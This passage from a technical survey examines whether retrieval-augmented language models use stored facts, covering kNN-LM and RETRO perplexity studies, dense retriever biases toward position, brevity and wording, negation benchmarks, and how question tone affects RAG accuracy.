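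On the test text, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the datastore contained only text that the base model had already seen in training. Matching short word sequences did not seem to explain the gain, because perplexity improved by only about 0.2 when the team instead mixed in an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences.

The researchers also examined by hand the cases where the neighbours helped most. One test passage describes a rugby tour organised by Joseph Warbrick and breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The next word is "development", to which the base model gave a probability of 0.124. Several stored contexts end in "impact on the", but nearly all the weight, 0.998, went to a sentence about Warbrick's lasting impact. In another case, the text breaks off after "Bizet's". The base model gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167,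 while the neighbours alone, before mixing, gave it 0.624, partly through a sentence about Mahler's opera programming. This case looks like looking up a fact. A third looks much more like copying, because the test passage about Anzac Day has a near-duplicate in the training text, which the model retrieved.

### Removing the copies

To measure how much of the gain comes from such duplicates, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, rebuilt the datastore without the passages that shared eight or more consecutive words with the evaluation text. They did this for WikiText-103 and for PG-19, a collection of books.

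| Test text | Base model | kNN-LM, full datastore | kNN-LM, overlaps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| PG-19 | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

About three quarters of the gain disappeared on WikiText-103, but only about 15% did on PG-19. Wikipedia articles repeat one another much more than novels do, so repeated text accounts for more of the famous WikiText-103 result than of the method's gains elsewhere.

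However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. To keep the shared phrase from leaking in, Drozdov and colleagues also removed the text around it, in a window of 200 tokens. A passage that shares eight words with a test article is often about the same subject, so they will also have removed relevant sentences that were worded differently. The three-quarters figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much literal matching contributes.

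The remaining gain isn't clear evidence of matching by meaning either, since matches of up to seven words were still allowed. In one PG-19 example, a man in a sentence by Saki is "laying his hand affectionately" on something, and a neighbour from another novel describes a different man doing so in the same words. In another, Thoreau floats down a "historic stream", and a useful neighbour has small craft on a "majestic stream". Both neighbours help to predict the next word, but neither has anything to do with whether a statement is true.

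Drozdov and colleagues also compared similarity between hidden states with overlap in wording. The kNN-LM helped most where the nearest key was very close, and about as reliably where the contexts shared many distinctive words. They then varied λ, giving the neighbours more weight when the best match was better. Test perplexity was 15.50 when they measured the match by hidden states and 15.54 when they measured it by shared words. On this collection, hidden states were therefore barely better than shared words for deciding when to use the neighbours, although both versions used hidden states to find them.

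### A gain without any retrieval

Part of a kNN-LM's improvement over its base model does not need stored text. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, replaced the datastore with a small trained table that has one vector for each word in the vocabulary. The system uses the table to make a second prediction from the hidden state that a kNN-LM uses as its key, then mixes this with the base model's prediction. In their setup, the base model had a perplexity of 21.75, the kNN-LM 19.10, and the version with the table 20.35. By their account, the table recovers about 55% of the gain. This part of the gain comes from combining predictions from two different states of the same network.

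They also found that a less accurate search worked better. Systems with millions of keys usually find neighbours approximately, to save time. Perplexity was 19.17 with approximate neighbours and distances, and 19.74 with exact ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the inaccuracy stops the system from fitting its training text too closely. A visitor who wants to know the closing day has no reason to prefer a less accurate search, so a system can evidently reach lower perplexity without getting better at looking up facts.

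The remaining gain still depended on the datastore, and perplexity kept falling almost linearly as the team went from using 5% of its entries to all of them. The team could not get the gain by mixing in a second model overtrained on the same text, so plain memorisation doesn't explain it. In these experiments, the datastore held only text that the base model had been trained on. But a new datastore entry could provide a closing day that changed after training, which the trained table could not do.

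### RETRO

A kNN-LM can only add up the words that followed its retrieved neighbours. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), which can process the retrieved text before predicting. RETRO works in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, a copy of BERT with fixed weights computes the chunk's embedding, and the system finds the stored chunks with the closest embeddings. It retrieves each of these along with the 64 tokens that followed it in its document. An encoder turns this text into vectors, which the language model uses at several of its layers while it predicts the next chunk.

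Working with chunks saves space. For the four billion tokens of Wikipedia, a kNN-LM's keys would take up 15 terabytes, compared with 215 gigabytes for RETRO's index. RETRO could therefore search a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, and its reported performance on the Pile, a large mixed text collection, was comparable to GPT-3's with 25 times fewer parameters. Because the retrieved text enters inside the network, RETRO has no λ that shows how much that text contributes. Measuring the contribution requires running the model with and without retrieval and comparing the results.

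With the full database, RETRO's perplexity on WikiText-103 fell to 3.92, which Borgeaud and colleagues attributed partly to test text that their filter had failed to remove from the database. Because copying could inflate their results, they sorted the evaluation chunks by the longest run of tokens each shared with its neighbours. Retrieval still helped on chunks with little overlap, and they concluded that RETRO both copies text and extracts more general knowledge.

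But a chunk with little overlap can still contain a few copied words. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the analysis token by token in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They trained their own RETRO, with about 425 million parameters excluding word embeddings, on 52 billion tokens, a small fraction of the original data. Retrieval lowered its loss (the average negative log probability of the right token) by 11% overall, by 42% on computer code and by 3% on Wikipedia.

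For each token, researchers counted how many consecutive tokens ending with it also appeared in a retrieved neighbour. When the count was five, the loss was only 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap, as if the model had switched to copying. For tokens that appeared in no neighbour, retrieval sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, with a slightly negative net effect. Almost all of the gain came from tokens that the neighbours contained.

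This is strong evidence that RETRO copies, but looking up a fact can require copying a word. If a neighbour gives Tuesday as the closing day and the right next word is "Tuesday", the token counts as overlapping however differently the two sentences are phrased. A model that looked up every fact perfectly would also show much of its gain on overlapping tokens. Norlund and colleagues found little sign that RETRO uses a neighbour to predict a word the neighbour doesn't contain, such as predicting "Tuesday" as the closing day from "open Wednesday to Monday".

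### Shared words beat similar embeddings

In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) measured how much retrieval lowered the perplexity of each chunk in their own RETRO model. This gain correlated more strongly with the share of tokens that the chunk had in common with its neighbours than with the closeness of their embeddings. The rank correlations were 0.49 and 0.33, and the difference was larger for Pearson correlation, at 0.42 against 0.13.

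They then replaced the dense retriever with BM25, which scores shared words, and left the trained model as it was.

| Retrieval | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 14.00 |
| Dense | 10.87 |
| Dense, then reranked by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 | 8.95 |

Switching to BM25 brought a further drop of 1.92, more than half the original benefit of retrieval. Reranking produced only about a fifth of that drop, because the dense search mostly missed the passages BM25 would have retrieved. On average, fewer than one of the four best BM25 neighbours was among the thousand that the dense search returned.

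RETRO therefore predicts text better when its neighbours resemble that text in wording. The task may partly explain this. Much ordinary text consists of names, phrases and code that recur word for word, and a retriever that finds these recurrences will lower perplexity whether or not it finds any facts. Doostmohammadi and colleagues measured only perplexity, and they note that they did not test free generation or question answering. Their comparison without retrieval is also weakened, like that of Norlund and colleagues, because the model had trained with retrieval before they switched it off. Doostmohammadi and colleagues argue that this matters little, since the original RETRO did about as well with retrieval off as a model trained without it.

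### Lower perplexity, same answers

RETRO can use retrieved facts after it is trained to do so. When Borgeaud and colleagues trained it further to answer the Natural Questions, with passages retrieved by DPR, it got 45.5% right, against 30.4% for a comparable model without retrieval. Retrieval helps the kNN-LM less with such questions. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added datastores to three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on 22 datasets. A datastore of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text from 10.63 to 9.74. But the model's score on Natural Questions fell from 23.18 to 22.53, and its score on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, fell from 22.72 to 22.53. Llama-3-8B gained a third of a point on Natural Questions and lost more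 than half a point on HotpotQA.

The kNN-LM's errors show that its lookup can match contexts that call for the same kind of next word but don't concern the same fact. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the base model correctly answered Tesco, but the kNN-LM answered "Asda". One of the retrieved contexts ended in "Supermarket giant", with "Asda" as its next word. The lookup treated this phrase as similar to the question because both call for a supermarket's name, although only the question is about being the largest. Another question was about a bomber introduced in 1938, the B-17. The neighbours shown for it all ended in "B-", one followed by "17" and two by "25", and the system answered B-25.

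The datastore did help with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, though not always by retrieving relevant text. A datastore of mathematics textbooks raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes from 79.74% to 82.55%. Geng and colleagues examined one success and called it coincidental, because the retrieved words had the right sentiment but came from passages unrelated to the review.

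To test whether the right entries had been missing, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the question sets, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours.

| Question set | Perplexity, without → with datastore | Score, without → with datastore |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | 255.76 → 9.41 | 55.80 → 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 → 8.91 | 23.64 → 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 → 8.15 | 25.14 → 49.85 |

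Scores rose a great deal, so better retrieval would help. But on the two sets where the model has to write out the answer, scores remained below 50 while perplexity fell by more than 90%. Geng and colleagues take this as a limit on the reasoning of kNN-LMs, but the way the model mixes its predictions could explain some of it. In their main experiments, the neighbours' weight, λ, was between 0.1 and 0.3. If they kept those values here, even unanimous neighbours could not have overturned a base model that gave a wrong word a probability more than 0.43 above that of the right one. The correct answer was also only one neighbour among many and was not guaranteed the largest weight.

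A higher λ would not have improved results with the ordinary datastore. Geng and colleagues searched for the value that gave the correct answers the highest probability on OpenBookQA and HotpotQA, and they ended up close to 0, where 0 means no retrieval.

### Why perplexity is the wrong evidence

Perplexity averages over all the words of a text, and few of them state the fact a reader wants. Suppose a page has 100 words, one of which is the closing day. Model A gives each ordinary word a probability of 0.10 and the correct day 0.50. Model B gives each ordinary word 0.12 and the correct day 0.01. Model B has the lower perplexity, 8.5 against 9.8, even though it will almost certainly give the wrong day. A datastore can likewise lower a model's perplexity by making it slightly better at common phrases, while making it worse at facts.

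A low perplexity, even on the fact words alone, also doesn't show whether the model got those words from the datastore or learned them in training. It doesn't show what the model would output if the fact were different, either. Testing that requires changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in the datastore and measuring the probability of both words. None of these experiments included this test, although in a kNN-LM it would take little more than replacing some values.

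### Work since 2025

Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* that a datastore mainly helps kNN-LMs predict frequent words and does not improve their predictions of rare ones. Khandelwal and colleagues had suggested that a datastore helps most with rare patterns such as factual knowledge. Nishida and colleagues point out that earlier work had mainly shown that kNN-LMs can retrieve rare contexts, which is different from predicting rare words. A datastore may therefore not help with surnames and place names, many of which are rare.

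*Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that with GPT-2 models, the neighbours typically give a probability above zero to only two or three of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For GPT-2-Large, the top token gets 93% of the neighbours' probability on average. The neighbours therefore usually agree almost completely, and λ, their weight in the final prediction, largely determines whether their choice prevails. When they agree on a wrong word, the correct one usually gets no probability from them and loses a fraction λ of the probability that the base model gave it.

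Some researchers now use the kNN-LM to study other things. *TokenShapley* (2025) builds a similar datastore to work out which parts of a context contributed to each output token. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses the datastore as a stand-in for memory of particular episodes. It tests whether retrieval makes up for language models' weaker grammatical judgements on sentences with rare words. The models tested are GPT-2 XL and a small model trained on 50 million words of child-directed speech.

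Other methods are designed to keep the benefit of nearest neighbours without searching for them. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses the closeness of contexts to construct smoother next-word probabilities and retrieves no neighbours when the model runs. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a separate network to reproduce the predictions a kNN retriever would make. One reason it gives is the size of the original method's datastore, which takes up nearly 500 gigabytes for WikiText-103 even with a small GPT-2 model.

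Replacing the datastore with a network that imitates it may be worthwhile for perplexity, but it gives up the design's main advantage for tracking facts. If the Harwick museum moves its closing day, somebody can find the value "Tuesday" in a datastore and replace it. Once that value is part of a network's weights, changing it means training the network again.

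## Do retrievers pick passages for the facts they contain?

When a kNN-LM gave "Asda" as the largest supermarket chain in the UK, its lookup had matched the kind of word needed but not the fact. The retriever in a RAG system can make a similar mistake with a whole passage. Asked when the Harwick museum shuts, it might return a short notice that names the museum three times but doesn't mention opening hours.

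Ordinary accuracy scores don't show why a retriever chose a passage. Passages that contain an answer usually name the right subject and share words with the question, so a retriever can score well by matching only the subject and wording. To test whether it also responds to the answer itself, researchers need pairs of passages that differ in a single property.

### Pairs that differ in one property

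In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from Re-DocRED, a dataset made for a different task. It consists of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked the relationships that the text states. Each relationship is a triple, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). The team turned each triple into a question, such as "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", whose answer is the last item. They kept only questions for which exactly one sentence in the article, the evidence sentence, named both the subject and the answer. The annotations also show which other sentences mention either one, so the team could move, add or remove sentences and know whether the answer was still there.

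| Property tested | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the answer | Evidence sentence, then neutral sentences | Sentence naming the subject but not the answer, then the same neutral sentences |
| Position | Evidence sentence first | Evidence sentence last |
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence, then the rest of the article |
| Repetition | Evidence sentence and two sentences naming the subject again | Evidence sentence and two that don't name it |
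| Literal match | Subject's name as in the question | Another name for the same subject |

They ran each test on 250 pairs with dense retrievers such as Contriever and Dragon+, and summarised the results with a paired t-statistic:

t = (average of score A − score B) / (standard error of that average)

With 250 pairs, a t value beyond about 1.97 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Most retrievers scored passages higher when they contained the answer, and this effect was clearest for the two Dragon models. The exception was the original Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text and on average scored the passage without the answer higher. But the retrievers also scored passages higher when they were short, put the evidence first, repeated the subject's name or spelled it as the question did. These effects were often stronger than that of the answer. For matching the question's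 spelling, for example, t was 16.62 for Dragon+ and 14.37 for a version of Contriever trained on labelled questions.

Retrievers probably favor shorter passages because each additional sentence dilutes the evidence in the passage's single embedding. Fayyaz and colleagues call this dilution a "pollution effect".

A large t-statistic shows that a difference is consistent, but not that it is big enough to reorder a real ranking. With 250 pairs, a t of 16.62 means the average difference was about as large as the typical variation between pairs. Both passages contain the answer in every test except the first, so choosing the shorter one does no harm by itself. These preferences do harm when they place a passage without the answer above one that has it.

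### The combined test

To see whether that happens, the team paired a passage containing the answer with a foil that lacks it but is favored by all the preferences. The foil consists of the subject's name twice, followed by a sentence that mentions the subject but not the answer. The evidence passage has the evidence sentence in the middle, with four sentences from an unrelated article on each side. For the question of who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil repeats the title and adds that the game received mixed reviews. The evidence passage names the publisher in the middle of a description of a Nigerian town.

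| Retriever | Evidence passage scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERT (v2) | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

Picking at random would have given 50%. Neither ReasonIR-8B's much greater size nor ColBERT's word-by-word comparison helped much.

The passages are extreme, though. Few real documents include a fact about a video game in a description of the geography of Sokoto state, and it is reasonable for a retriever to treat such a text as mostly about Nigeria. A system that returns ten passages could also return both. The figures are therefore a worst case, not an estimate of how often retrieval fails in use. They would matter most where someone writes passages to get them retrieved.

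Fayyaz and colleagues then gave the passages to two generators. With the evidence passage, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 88.0%, so both usually found the one relevant sentence among nine. With the foil, accuracy was slightly lower than with no passage, partly because the models sometimes replied that the document did not give the information. That reply counts as a failure in the scoring, but it is better than a guess from memory for someone who wants answers that depend on the text.

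A final version of the foil added a sentence with a plausible but false answer. The retrievers scored this version above the evidence passage every time, and the team reports a 34% drop in performance compared with providing no documents. The generators could use the evidence when they received it, but the retrievers would have returned the false passage instead.

### Evidence late in a long document

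Position is the most studied of these effects. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) reused existing datasets to compare questions whose answers come early in a text with questions whose answers come late. Embedding models and ColBERT-style models both did markedly worse on late answers, although the ColBERT-style models seemed easier to improve with the same training. BM25 and rerankers were largely unaffected. For BM25, this is because the formula counts words regardless of where they appear.

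Late answers tend to occur in long documents, which are harder to represent anyway. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, therefore compared positions only among documents of similar length. Their benchmark has 310 datasets in ten languages, with questions that a language model wrote about a known stretch of each document. They divided the documents into 20 equal parts and measured how well a retriever did when the relevant text lay in each part. The Position Sensitivity Index compares the extremes:

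PSI = 1 − (score at the worst position / score at the best position)

A PSI of 0 means position makes no difference, and a PSI of 0.34 means the score at the worst position is 34% lower than at the best.

| Embedding model | PSI, documents up to 512 tokens | PSI, documents of about 1,536 to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| KaLM-Embedding-12B | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 0.14 | 0.22 |
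| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average of ten models | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Most of the models favoured the beginning of a document, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end. A model can also have a low PSI because it retrieves poorly at every position, which leaves little room for its score to drop. KaLM-Embedding-12B had the highest score of the ten on MMTEB, a standard collection of retrieval tests, but its nDCG@10 fell from 0.74 on the shortest documents to 0.28 on the longest. This ranking score is 1 when the right document always comes first.

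Cutting documents into short passages, as DPR did with its 100-word blocks, should avoid much of this. But Fayyaz and colleagues found that position mattered in their single-article passages too, and many systems now index much longer blocks.

### Where the position bias comes from

Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between position bias and a model's size, attention mechanism or way of condensing a text into one embedding. The bias may instead come from the training data. In MS MARCO, a collection of search queries that many developers use to train retrievers, most of the relevant text is near the beginning of documents.

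Earlier studies had observed this pattern without changing the training data to see the effect. Yu, Han and Park (2026) varied the data in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* They split Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that only one part could answer. They kept a question only if three rerankers all scored the intended part clearly above the others. They then trained eight language models as retrievers, each on four sets of about 41,000 examples. The answers were all at the beginning in one set, all in the middle in another and all at the end in a third. The fourth set mixed the three positions equally.

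All eight models were biased toward the part of the passage where answers appeared in their training data. When the answer lay within the first 100 characters or so of a passage, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. For answers beyond character 500, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Training on the equal mixture cut the PSI by 56–87% compared with the worst of the one-sided sets.

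The likely reason is that when the relevant sentence nearly always comes first, the encoder can lower the contrastive loss by representing mostly the opening. The architecture still has some influence, because a few of the models' earlier tendencies survived this training. Yu and colleagues also left out hard negatives, which commercial retrievers commonly use, so rebalancing the data might affect those retrievers differently.

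Developers may not notice the bias, because it can raise scores on common benchmarks. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where most of the evidence is near the beginning of documents, the models trained on early answers averaged 0.491, compared with 0.357 for those trained on the equal mixture. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the equal mixture did better, with 0.393 against 0.351. A developer who chose a retriever by its FEVER score would therefore get the one more likely to miss facts at the bottom of a page, such as a closing day.

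### A changed fact against a longer rewrite

All but the first of the paired tests keep the fact constant and vary something else. A more direct test changes the fact in one copy of a text and the style in another, then measures which change affects the embedding more. Adeola (2026) built such a benchmark, FOF-Bench, in *Focus On Facts*. It has 83,263 triplets, each with an original text, a near-copy with one altered fact, and a longer rewrite that is meant to keep every fact. In one triplet, the original describes calculations for charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy changes "magnesium" to "beryllium", while the rewrite keeps magnesium and describes the same calculations at greater length.

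In 99.58% of 8,327 triplets, the embedding model F2LLM-v2-80M put the near-copy, which changed a fact, closer to the original than the rewrite, which kept the facts. An embedding that represented facts above all would do the opposite. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copy and 0.827 for the rewrite, so rewriting the text lowered the similarity about twenty times as much as changing a fact.

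Length accounts for part of this. The rewrites average 574 words and the originals 116, so the test compares a small edit with a text about five times as long. The gap was 0.119 for the quarter of triplets whose rewrites expanded least and 0.217 for the quarter whose rewrites expanded most. Even in the least expanded quarter, some rewrites were more than three times as long as their originals, so the test doesn't show what the model would do with a paraphrase of equal length. Nobody checked by hand whether the rewrites kept the facts.

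FOF-Bench also compares texts with each other, whereas a retriever compares questions with passages. The Harwick question names no day, so an embedding that barely changes when Tuesday is replaced with Wednesday is suitable for that search. This insensitivity becomes a problem when the query itself states a fact, as when a system looks for evidence to support a claim.

Adeola then trained the model on such triplets, with the near-copies as hard negatives. The share of correct choices on the test set rose from 0.42% to 29.37%. The difference in similarity moved in the right direction in 98.5% of the triplets, but in most of them not far enough to change the order. On another dataset, however, where the task was to find all versions of the same text, the training lowered precision from 98.8% to 88.4%. The trained model also gave low similarity to some accurate summaries because they left out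 details. A question leaves out nearly everything in the passage that answers it, so this tendency would probably hurt a retriever.

This is one small model with 80 million parameters, and larger ones might do better. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with documents that share over 90% of their words, such as drug trial reports that differ in year, phase and measured value. Embedding retrieval ranked the right document first only 20% of the time, while choosing at random from each group of four would be right 25% of the time. But the test used only 40 documents, so it adds little to the estimate of how common the problem is.

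### Negation

A single "not" can reverse the answer to a question while leaving the topic and nearly all the words unchanged. NevIR, which Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme released in 2023, tests whether retrievers respond to such changes. It contains pairs of passages that are almost identical except for a negation. Each passage comes with a question that fits it better than it fits the other passage. A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions.

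Guessing would therefore succeed 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation can do much worse, because it tends to score the same passage higher for both questions and gets no credit. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and added newer models, and most dense retrievers scored below chance.

| Model | Type | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|
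| TF-IDF | Shared words | 2.0% |
| DPR | Dense retriever | 6.5% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Dense retriever | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Dense retriever | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B | Reranker | 50.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Reranker | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Language model ordering a list | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Language model ordering a list | 77.3% |

The models that read the question and passage together do best, as one would expect, since whether a "not" matters depends on the question. Larger models didn't always do better. The Jina reranker, with 278 million parameters, beat MonoT5-3B, which has about ten times as many. People got all the pairs right in the original study, although some items seem to need outside knowledge. GPT-4o and o3-mini both failed on one such item, which asked whether an event was officially organised, when one passage described exhibitions as formal and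 the other as informal.

Training on NevIR's own examples raised dense retrievers to around 50% and a reranker to around 75%, but it could damage ordinary search. One dense retriever, trained until it did best on negation, reached 50.1% but scored 0.06 on MS MARCO, an ordinary search benchmark. Stopping its training at a compromise between the two gave 48.9% on negation and 0.20 on MS MARCO. When van den Elsen and colleagues tested the trained models on questions that exclude something, such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands, only the reranker improved.

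NevIR usually gives the model only two passages. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead searched a single collection of all 2,081 test passages. They combined the scores of three retrievers: BM25, one that learns weights for words, and a dense retriever from the Qwen3-Embedding series. Two rerankers, the cross-encoder BGE and the language model Qwen3-14B, then reordered the top 20 results. Qwen3-14B graded each passage from 0 to 4.

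| | Combined search | With BGE | With Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage above its counterpart | 52.30% | 69.77% | 77.45% |
| Both questions of a pair right | 10.79% | 43.36% | 58.99% |
| Right passage ranked first overall | 33.59% | 57.02% | 59.21% |
| Right passage in the top three | 86.18% | 95.07% | 92.76% |

The combined search performed close to chance at picking which of the two passages fitted the question. Bian and colleagues report only the combination, so its dense retriever might do better or worse alone. Both rerankers improved the order considerably, but Qwen3-14B gave the two passages the same grade in 27% of cases. This was usually the top grade, which in effect rated a passage and its near-opposite as both fully satisfying the question. When the grades differed, the order was right 91.9% of the time. These results may overstate the rerankers' ability, since NevIR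 has been public since 2023 and could be in their training data.

### Is finding the topic enough?

One reply is that a retriever only has to find the topic, because the generator can find the fact. Bian and colleagues' results give this considerable support. Their combined search barely distinguished between the two passages, but it put both in the top 20 for 2,629 of 2,736 questions. A generator would have received the right passage a third of the time if it read only the top result, and 86% of the time if it read the top three.

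System designers already divide the work this way. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) advises that in a system with a reranker, the first search should be fast and miss as little as possible, since the reranker does most of the relevance judging. Training a single score to do both jobs has repeatedly gone badly. One example is the retriever whose ordinary search collapsed after training on negation. In another, Bian and colleagues trained a ranker only to order the two passages of each pair. It ordered 56.62% of the pairs correctly, slightly more than the combined search, but the right passage's average rank dropped from 4 to 92.

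However, the reply holds only if the passage with the fact reaches the generator. That was fairly easy in a collection of 2,081 passages, but it would be harder among the 21 million that DPR searched. It also depends on the other passages in the collection. In the combined test by Fayyaz and colleagues, nearly any foil outranked the evidence, so enough foils could fill the whole prompt and leave the evidence out.

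Contradictory documents can crowd a ranking in a similar way. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added edited documents to six collections, with each new document negating a point in an existing one, and measured what share of the points worth covering appeared in the top 20 results. The share fell in every collection for BM25, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a recent Jina model, by 5 to 27 percentage points. Part of the fall is probably arithmetic, because the negated points were added to the points to cover while the number of results stayed at 20. But a real system also has a fixed number of places, and if the original and the negated version don't both fit, the generator may get no sign of the conflict.

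A later stage also has to be able to tell the passages apart. Rerankers do this better than retrievers, but they still get a substantial share of the negation pairs wrong. Rerankers that read a whole list at once can also be influenced by a passage's position in the list, so a retriever's ordering mistakes can affect the reranker that is supposed to correct them. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes a training method intended to remove this bias.

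Finally, the question and the passages must contain enough information to show which passage to use. NevIR guarantees this, because each question fits one passage better than the other. If the Harwick corpus contains both the March and April copies of the visitor page, the question about the closing day fits both equally well, so the generator needs a date to choose between them. If the date was in a page header that the indexing software removed, no later step can recover it.

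## Do tone and phrasing change what is retrieved and what is answered?

Visitors may use different tones to ask which day the Harwick Maritime Museum closes. One writes "hey what day's the harwick museum closed again", another begins "Would you be so kind as to tell me", and few would type the neutral "On which day does the Harwick Maritime Museum shut?" The closing day doesn't depend on who is asking, so a system that tracks it should answer "Tuesday" each time. Passages vary in tone too. Besides the museum's dry visitor page, the corpus might contain an excited blog post and a travel guide written by a language model, and they might not all give the same day.

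### Rewording the question

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, changed the wording of questions and measured how much worse RAG systems did. They took questions from four datasets. PopQA and EntityQuestions contain tidy questions about named people and things, while Natural Questions and MS MARCO contain real search queries. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the questions to be less formal, harder to read or more polite, and simple programs added typos or translated the questions into Afrikaans and back. For each kind of change, they sampled 5,000 questions per dataset. Two dense retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, supplied five passages per question to nine open generators with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

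Performance fell on all the rewrites. The average relative drop was 16.52% in answer match, 19.60% in F1 and 41.15% in exact match. On MS MARCO, where answer match started at about 0.2, a 16.52% drop is about three percentage points.

The three figures differ so much because the measures treat extra words differently. Exact match gives credit only if the whole output is identical to a reference answer, while answer match gives credit if the output contains the reference answer anywhere. F1 lies between them:

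F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

where P is the share of the output's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output. If the reference is "Tuesday" and the system writes "It shuts on Tuesday", answer match is 1, exact match is 0 and F1 is 2 · 0.25 · 1 / 1.25 = 0.4. The visitor learns the same thing either way.

Polite questions sometimes lead generators to write longer answers. On Natural Questions, exact match fell by 44.57% when the questions became more polite, but answer match fell by only 4.70% in the systems that used ModernBERT. Most of the exact-match loss therefore came from longer answers. But answer match can be too lenient, since it would accept "It could be Monday or Tuesday" when the answer is Monday. For one system, ModernBERT with Qwen2.5-72B, Cao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini judge the answers. The table gives the relative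 drops, averaged over the four datasets.

| Change to the question | Drop in answer match | Drop by GPT-5-mini's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| More polite | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Less formal | 11.6% | 6.3% |
| Typos | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Harder to read | 13.8% | 14.1% |
| Translated and back | 26.2% | 23.9% |

Changes in politeness and formality, the two closest to pure tone, did the least harm as judged by GPT-5-mini. Translation caused the largest drop on both measures, but it often changes more than style. In one example it turned the ship name HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey", and a retriever depends heavily on such names. The human check on the rewrites would not have caught this error, because annotators rejected a translated question only if a name had more than two altered characters.

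Some of the other rewrites also changed what was asked. "Complex carbohydrates are stored in animals in the form of" became a polite question about how animals store them, and a correct reply could leave out the word "glycogen". The informal rewrites were about 14 tokens longer than the originals on average, because GPT-4o-mini added phrases like "I'm kinda curious!" People who write casually often write less, so these results may not carry over to them.

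### Does the loss arise in search or in reading?

Rewording questions lowered recall, the measure of how well the top five passages cover the answer, by an average of 16.7% for Contriever and 13.3% for ModernBERT. The worst case was informal questions on MS MARCO, where Contriever's recall fell by 40.41% and ModernBERT's by 15.55%. Often the right passage was still in the ranking, but lower. With typos, Contriever's recall fell by 22.2% when it returned five passages but by 12.0% when it returned a hundred.

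Cao and colleagues also gave the questions to the generators alone, without retrieval. Performance on PopQA fell by 10.78%, compared with 22.53% for the full RAG systems. Informal wording barely affected the generators alone. Retrieval therefore seems to cause a large part of the loss, and probably most of the loss from informal wording.

Subtracting one percentage from the other would not give retrieval's exact share, though, because a generator without passages answers from parametric memory, which is a different task from reading. In the formula answer = G(q, R(q, C)), the question q goes to both the retriever R and the generator G, so an experimenter can reword it for one at a time. Suppose a system gets 60% right when both receive the original wording. If it gets 51% when only the retriever receives the rewrite and 57% when only the generator does, accuracy falls nine points through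 search and three through reading. If it falls more than twelve points when both receive the rewrite, the two effects make each other worse.

The loss was smaller with larger generators. On PopQA, the drop for hard-to-read questions shrank from 22.35% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 16.25% with the 72-billion-parameter version.

### Which styles do embedding models favour?

The passages can also vary in style while the question stays the same. Hongliu Cao (2025), who did not work on *Out of Style*, tested this in *Writing Style Matters*. He took the Wikipedia passage that answers each question in the Natural Questions test set and had GPT-4o rewrite it in nine styles, including a clear and simple one, one with emojis and internet slang, and an emotive one with metaphors and stories. Each retriever then ranked the original and its nine rewrites for the question.

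If a model had no preference, all ten versions would have about the same average rank. Cao measured the departure from this with an "unfairness score":

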